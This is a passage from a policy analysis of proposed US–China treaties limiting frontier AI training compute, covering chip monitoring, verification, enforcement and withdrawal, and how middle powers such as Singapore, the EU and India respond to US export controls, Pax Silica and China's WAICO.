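| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
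| Smaller training | Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Owning AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in its data centre. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless a Council member objected.

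The ban on new training would start below the level that many developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite the Washington treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below what states already possess. The comparison is incomplete because the naval powers scrapped ships to meet their limits, while this draft would let everyone keep using existing models.

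Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under favourable conditions, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A single hidden cluster of this size would therefore be too slow for forbidden training, although somebody might try to link several.

Each member would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, place them in declared facilities and register the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and electricity measurements inside the data centre would help show what the chips were doing.

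The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Citing earlier research, Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without seeking permission. They don't like restricting research, but they think limits on chips would soon become useless without such restrictions.

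### What would happen to states that refused?

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once their leaders understand the danger. The main reward for joining would be access to chips. Normally, members could buy AI chips from one another, but sellers in member states could not sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Sellers would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made to a 28-nanometre standard or better. Manufacturers reached that standard more than a decade ago, so the rule would cover many ordinary products.

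Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states through the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could stop this too.

If a state seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members would usually begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or seize the chips, or bomb the facilities that housed them. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat had ended and take no territory. It could act without the Council's permission, but the Council would review the attack afterwards.

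Other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a state outside the agreement would not have made that promise. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war as terrible as the danger it was meant to prevent. The threat would be most credible against weak states, which are the least likely to build frontier AI.

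Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) relies much more on the reward. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. But Belfield would start with the United States and its allies and leave agreements with adversaries to the last phase of a joint allied project to develop frontier AI, so his plan is not built around a US–China agreement.

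### How could states leave?

The draft treaty has no end date. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state might refuse, and cite North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as a warning.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts with a similar limit on training but assumes different signatories, namely NATO's 32 members and China. No member could switch off another's chips, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

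| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Starting members | United States and China on the Council, with as many other members as possible | NATO members and China |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters | None specified |

During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke leaves the conditions open because experts do not yet agree on what would make further development safe.

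Finke derived the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave four months' notice could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

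On this reasoning, failing to extend the agreement would also weaken it among its own members. The escalator clause made the London naval treaty of 1930 vulnerable to outsiders in the same way. Finke's clause would go further by letting a leader abandon the agreement entirely, with little time for anyone to dissuade it.

Finke suggests that if unanimity seemed out of reach, a chosen group of signatories could decide whether to move to the next phase. He does not name the group, but the United States and China would be hard to leave out. His agreement could therefore end up depending on a bargain between those two states, although it does not begin with one.

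### Do two states control enough?

Neither the United States nor China controls the supply of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the supply of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Nvidia designs most AI chips. China has a smaller supply chain of its own.

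Belfield compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration would make a limit on chips easier to enforce, but only if the suppliers' governments cooperated.

A state's share of frontier capacity is therefore a poor guide to its importance. In the k-group example, the Netherlands might count for almost nothing, yet tracking of new chips would have a serious gap if the Dutch government refused to take part. Membership based on NATO, as in Finke, would include the Netherlands but neither Taiwan nor South Korea.

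The draft treaty would require the Executive Council's consent for every sale of AI chip-making equipment, even between members. China could stop ASML from supplying a factory in South Korea, and the United States could stop it from supplying one in China. The Dutch and South Korean governments would therefore have good reason to demand seats on the Council before they signed, and they would have more to bargain with than Italy had in 1921.

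Taiwan is the most difficult case, because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT, through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. This arrangement is a useful precedent for inspections, but it did not give Beijing a veto over the equipment in Taiwan's most important factories.

How many other states could break a limit depends on how low it is. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, so only a few giant companies could afford them. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below that scale. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s, which together cost about $31 million in 2025, could reach it in twelve days, and many governments could afford that.

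At least one laboratory outside the United States and China had passed this level by 2023. That year the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, reported that it had trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The model has 180 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the proposed limit.

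An agreement with a higher limit would need fewer members, but it would also allow more capable systems. The two governments could enforce a limit near the current frontier with help from a few chip suppliers. To enforce the lower limit in the draft, they would need most of the world to join.

No agreement could recall models that developers have already released. Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using such models. Their draft would prohibit only large-scale further training, so someone with sixteen H100s could still modify a downloaded model for about a week without permission.

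They considered this tolerable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for running them to contribute much to superintelligence. Developers have released stronger models since then. The longer the two governments take to reach an agreement, the more capable the models that will remain available despite it.

### A different pair from 1922

In 1921 Britain wanted good relations with the United States and was ready to accept naval parity. The United States and China are strategic rivals, and the United States leads in AI models, by around seven months according to Finke.

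An equal limit on new training would not make the two countries equal, because each could keep the models it already had. The Five-Power Treaty could make fleets equal over time because old battleships needed replacing, but software does not wear out as ships do. China could therefore remain seven months behind while the limit lasted, and an American veto over chip-making equipment could keep it behind in hardware too.

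Soviet leaders faced a similar problem in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could badly hurt the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

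American leaders could object for the opposite reason. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", because the United States could no longer use its advantage to build better systems. Both governments could regard the same limit as a loss, and they would probably accept it only if they feared superintelligence more than each other.

The United States and China are better placed in one respect than Britain and the United States were in 1922. The Five-Power Treaty gave Britain and the United States 61 per cent of the permitted capital-ship tonnage and Japan another 18 per cent, so an agreement without Japan would have been unsafe. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and no third state seems to be as important as Japan was then. Rivals that work together can also put more pressure on a third state, as the theory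 of nuclear collusion suggests.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that an agreement would restrain only the United States. In their view, American companies would obey it because American courts and institutions enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own developers did not. They compare the violations they expect from China with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also argue that because China is behind, it would gain from anything that slowed the leader.

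Dodge and Hochberg argue on technical grounds that inspectors would have nothing useful to inspect, because the same model can draft a legal document and plan a cyberattack with no visible change between the two. They therefore want the United States to deny China chips, equipment, cloud services and expertise, and to press its allies to do the same.

The warning about incentives is sound, since both leaders in the k-group example gain from undetected cheating. But the evidence offered about China comes mainly from trade and from other countries' treaties, so it does not show that China would break an agreement on AI. If China really expected superintelligence to be uncontrollable, it would also have its own reason to stop.

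The technical argument works well against a ban on harmful uses of AI. It is less convincing against a limit on training, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg want to control those same chips through export restrictions. They cite smuggling and cloud rental as evidence that the present restrictions work poorly, but both are as much a problem for their own policy as for a treaty.

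*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the two governments could check on each other if one had the money and skill to cheat. The first task would be to find the chips. Inspectors could count them and install cameras to make sure they stayed in place. The time a chip took to answer signals from servers around the world could also show where it was, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer.

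Inspectors would then have to show that nobody was using those chips for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records what each chip has done, and inspectors repeat a sample of that work in a facility that both governments trust. The inspectors would then add up the chip-hours they could not explain and check whether these were enough for a forbidden run. The main obstacle is that each side would worry about the facility leaking secrets.

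A simpler method would limit the flow of data between chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, much more than chips using a finished model to answer written questions. Operators could connect 128 chips to one another at high speed and give the group only a slow link to the outside. Users could still run existing models, but the group could not efficiently join others for a large training run. According to Scher and Thiergart, this would probably need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

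They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers, which governments could introduce without new technology. Another possibility is a secure processor attached to each chip, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years. But most of the methods they reviewed would take years to develop. Engineers are also learning to spread training over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips.

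Physical access could replace much of the missing technology, but Lamberth and Scharre, quoting Coe and Vaynman, note that information proving compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The draft treaty therefore allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. That would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but a military data centre is an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

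The rules for special inspections have a more basic flaw. Any member could request one at a suspected site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval would require consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory, leaving the other to rely on its inspectors at declared sites, whistleblowers and its own intelligence services.

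Other members would have even less evidence of US and Chinese compliance. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with Washington and Beijing, but it would not have to share it with the rest. A government in Paris or New Delhi could have its own chips closely inspected while relying largely on US and Chinese assurances that they were obeying the same limits.

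## How do middle and outside powers respond to US–China talks on AI?

Other governments had begun to take positions on AI before the United States and China announced the SI Dialogue in September 2026. An American group on AI supply chains had 24 signatories by June, and a Chinese organisation gained 29 founding members in July. In September, leaders from twenty countries signed an appeal for international oversight, but neither Washington nor Beijing joined. Critics outside the two countries complain that they have no seat in the talks, that Washington can cut off their access to models and chips, and that rules bind weak states more than strong ones. The complaint about access is the best supported, but it concerns American decisions, not agreements between the two powers.

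### No seat in the talks

The most direct protests came from commentators. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, published in The Brussels Times, the economist Alicia García Herrero wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing intended to slow down, and that the rest of the world, including Europe, was "not part of the conversation". *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, said the two countries had "built a private room for themselves".

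The Indian article also said that exclusion could matter even before the two countries agreed on any limits. If Washington and Beijing are the first to define an AI incident, or the level of capability that should trigger action, other governments may find those definitions hard to change. The article urged India to help shape them now.

Officials were more careful. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a Brussels conference on 29 September that the EU would keep seeking international agreements on AI safety despite American opposition, according to the Armenian news site Mitk.am. She was responding to Trump's rejection of global rules, not to the SI Dialogue. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in China on 19 November, the European Commission said it was too early to assess the results (Fakti.bg's *Brussels Does Not Comment on Trump's Friendships*).

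Some governments have accepted Washington's term for AI. In early October, sixteen countries, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and Indonesia, joined the United States in endorsing a plan to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). This suggests that these governments did not think the name worth disputing, though it does not show that they approve of the SI Dialogue.

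### Restricted access to models and chips

In June 2026 a US export-control order required the California AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

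The US–China talks worried governments that had already sided with Washington. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion held that July under rules of anonymity. Participants said many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models.

On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send certain advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. It said chips sent to these countries were more likely than normal to reach forbidden destinations. The department also restricted data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that had been legal until then. It said in a press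 release, quoted in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, that it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements".

According to *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI in Asianet Newsable, officials will judge each export application separately, partly by how well the importing country enforces its own export controls. A data centre needs a licence once it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators must also find out who ultimately owns their customers.

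Reports differ on when the rule took effect. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives 19 November. That date fits the mid-February deadline in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, because data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence.

Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that the rule would hurt operators with Chinese customers most. It would also affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that wanted to own their chips, while companies that rented from an American cloud provider would be less affected. He expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Lenders had put some Malaysian data-centre deals on hold before the announcement.

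Singapore and Malaysia chose to cooperate with the new US controls on chip exports. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" for local companies (The Business Times, *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply (Head Topics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it had a lot to lose from a dispute with the government that controls the supply of chips.

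### Rules that bind the weak more than the strong

The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report their shipments. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore with chips that a Singaporean competitor needs a licence to buy. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* calls the result a "two-tier operating environment".

Non-nuclear states had a similar complaint about inspections under the NPT. But the NPT favoured both superpowers, whereas the chip rule favours American companies over all others and mainly targets Chinese ones. The chip rule is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment by the United States, but it provides little evidence of what a joint US–China rule would look like.

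Concern about a joint US–China rule is still mostly about the future. In a Bloomberg column that Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi* summarises, Lionel Laurent warned that if Washington and Beijing ever agreed on how fast to develop frontier AI, the EU might have to apply rules that others had set, though he thought such an agreement far from certain. A cap on new training could also freeze the gap between countries that have advanced systems and those that do not, and India has argued that governments should not use AI rules to do this.

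### Joining Washington's group or Beijing's

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and computing needed for AI. Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a non-binding text that calls a reliable supply chain indispensable to their economic security. Ten new members joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

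Pax Silica's material rewards have been modest so far. After the summit, the State Department offered funding for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, beginning with a system to speed technology shipments through Panama's ports. Several participants in the July discussion asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

In March, EU member states refused to let the Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, was touring Europe at the time to press the EU to join, while attacking its AI Act as an obstacle to innovation. France opposed joining at first, but the Commission signed the declaration for the EU on 25 June (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)).

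By November Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU governments objected to the new text's vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to provisions that might limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Three days after that report, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), still used "super intelligence".

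The Commission had not signed by the following day, but Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* said the Commission expected to do so soon, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The EU's delay had not removed the term it disliked. The EU could still influence the details, because the declaration is non-binding and leaves much of the work to five proposed groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Key4biz warned that, with those details unsettled, European governments might later have to coordinate restrictions without any guarantee of access to the technology.

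Singapore's experience supports that warning. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the chip rule named it a day later.

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. China presented it as a way to help countries build their own AI and contrasted it with an exclusive club. Participants in the July discussion were doubtful, noting that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and saw more show than firm commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download.

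The two groups are already competing for members. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. The draft said that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment and ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. WAICO was the obvious target, but the draft did not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a project run by middle powers.

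Washington was preparing its own talks with Beijing at the time. Talks are less of a commitment than joining an organisation, but a smaller government could reasonably ask why it should avoid Chinese-led bodies while the United States negotiated with China directly.

### Pooling capacity

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos early in 2026 that middle powers should work together, warning that those not at the table would be on the menu. Laurent applied this warning to the September summit but doubted Carney's solution. He thought such partnerships were inherently unstable, and that the EU would still have to make its own decisions faster even if it joined one.

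Brookings turns the idea into an industrial plan in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing centres, testing and other work that is too expensive for each alone. Each would decide how to use the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. They could not beat China on price, because it accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

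Guaranteed government purchases would support the companies involved. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, while the EU's latest programme for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion in public money. Even a small share of this spending could matter more than the subsidy. Members would receive access according to what they contributed, and major spending would need approval from a large majority. No single government would have a veto, whereas the draft treaty on superintelligence would give one each to Washington and Beijing.

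Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings suggests as a starting point, has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and industry. South Korea's government runs a programme in which domestic groups compete to build large models. The country's science ministry counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

Money and time are the main weaknesses. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while existing European funding instruments could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Noetra does not expect its main robotics model until about 2030. It also plans to use around 27,500 Nvidia chips, so another American licence rule could halt its work.

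Europe's record is mixed as well. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital, customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards without producing a rival to the American companies. The plan could eventually make a sudden loss of access less damaging. It would do less to gain a place in talks about frontier AI, because it is designed not to compete with the United States and China across the whole field.

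### Supply and neutrality as leverage

A state that supplies something the leaders need could demand a say in return. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, attended the first Pax Silica summit but did not sign the declaration, and joined six months later. The delay kept its options open, but it is unclear whether the Dutch gained anything from it.

Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to make mutual dependence more visible, so that all sides have a reason for restraint, and not to use their chip supplies as a threat. Washington could respond to a threat by restricting processors and cloud services, or by putting pressure on security ties. The advice is prudent for countries that rely on American protection, but by following it they would not use the best bargaining position any middle power has.

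Other states try to stay useful to both sides. Kazakhstan has gone furthest, joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. If Washington sent the draft letter and enforced it, Kazakhstan would probably have to choose between them. India belongs to Pax Silica and has stayed out of WAICO, partly because it distrusts China. The Tribune argues that India still has leverage because American and Chinese companies both want access to its market.

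Singapore's main asset is its reputation as a place where businesses follow the law. Nvidia had attributed 22 per cent of its chip revenue to sales through Singapore, but only about 1 per cent of the chips stayed there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government knew how data centres in Singapore used those chips and could help American officials check. His government had already worked with them on a June 2025 inspection at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company later accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

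On the day Wong spoke, Singapore and the United States agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access. Singapore could therefore bargain with Washington after the rule was written, but only over how it was applied.

### Making rules without the two leaders

On 21 September, three days before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Finland and Norway launched an appeal on AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and call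 states together when AI crossed a dangerous threshold.

The signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and European governments. Wong signed because the risks "cross borders", so safeguards would need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The appeal would give many governments the kind of incident reports that the US–China channel is meant to give the United States and China.

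A government could sign the appeal without distancing itself from Washington, as this table of selected states shows. A "no" means only that a state was not among the first signatories, since other leaders could still endorse the appeal.

| States | Pax Silica | September appeal | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Named in November chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
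| Australia, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Germany, Netherlands, Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No | No |

AI declarations backed by both the United States and China have tended to require little. In February 2026, both were among the 86 countries that endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI at a summit in New Delhi, but it contained no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026)). At that year's summit on military AI, 35 states endorsed the final text, but the United States and China did not.

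The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 member states. The United States took part at working level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments may therefore worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

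Some participants in the July discussion in Geneva thought it had given governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America their first real chance to influence global AI rules. Others found it too abstract. The General Assembly has approved only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The forty-expert scientific panel that reports to the Dialogue has a three-year term, but its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise its evidence.

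A power with a large market can also make rules without waiting for the UN. Brookings notes that the EU has changed the behaviour of big American technology companies by setting conditions for access to its market. The EU needs no permission from Washington or Beijing to do this, but the method works only when a company wants European customers, and it cannot stop a laboratory from developing a dangerous system for use elsewhere. The EU has also postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months.

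### Would outsiders benefit from a deal they did not write?

The argument that middle and outside powers would benefit from a US–China limit on AI starts with the concentration of computing power. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A limit that both countries obeyed would therefore cover most of the machines likely to produce the most dangerous systems. Other states would be safer without giving up anything, like the third state in the k-group example.

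A US–China agreement might also make wider agreements possible. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving downloadable models. If they are right, outsiders who block or ignore the bilateral talks could end up with no global rules.

These benefits are hypothetical so far, and the two governments have not promised to pass on warnings from their incident channel. Better relations between them could also hurt third states. Antonio Barroso of Bloomberg Economics thinks a longer US–China trade truce could leave Xi freer to pressure the EU. India would lose leverage if the two powers stopped competing for its market.

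The opposite argument is that governments that had no part in writing the rules would not work hard to enforce them, and their companies would profit from the gaps in enforcement. The best evidence is that Southeast Asian data centres increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers after the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

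This shows that businesses in third countries can seriously weaken a control, but not that exclusion led them to do so. The data-centre operators wanted paying customers, and renting to Chinese companies was legal. Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not close this loophole. Once Washington changed the rule, the Singaporean and Malaysian governments offered to cooperate.

A joint limit would also change the incentives. At present China gains when its companies find computing power abroad, so a data centre in Malaysia has willing Chinese customers backed by a powerful government. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to prevent large training runs, the same data centre could lose its Chinese customers and its American chips at once.

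However, cooperation between the two powers would remove an alternative that outsiders now have. Customers who find American models too expensive or unreliable can currently switch to Chinese ones. García Herrero reports that American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, fell from around 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year as cheaper Chinese models gained ground. If both countries restricted their best systems together, Europe, Japan and South Korea would have a stronger reason to build their own.

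That would take them years, and they would still need chips from suppliers that the two leaders could pressure. Smaller states have fewer options, and the terms of access may matter more to them than a seat at the talks. Singapore has already offered to help with inspections while asking for reliable supplies. Washington and Beijing could probably enforce a limit more easily if they offered every state reliable supplies in return for help with inspections.
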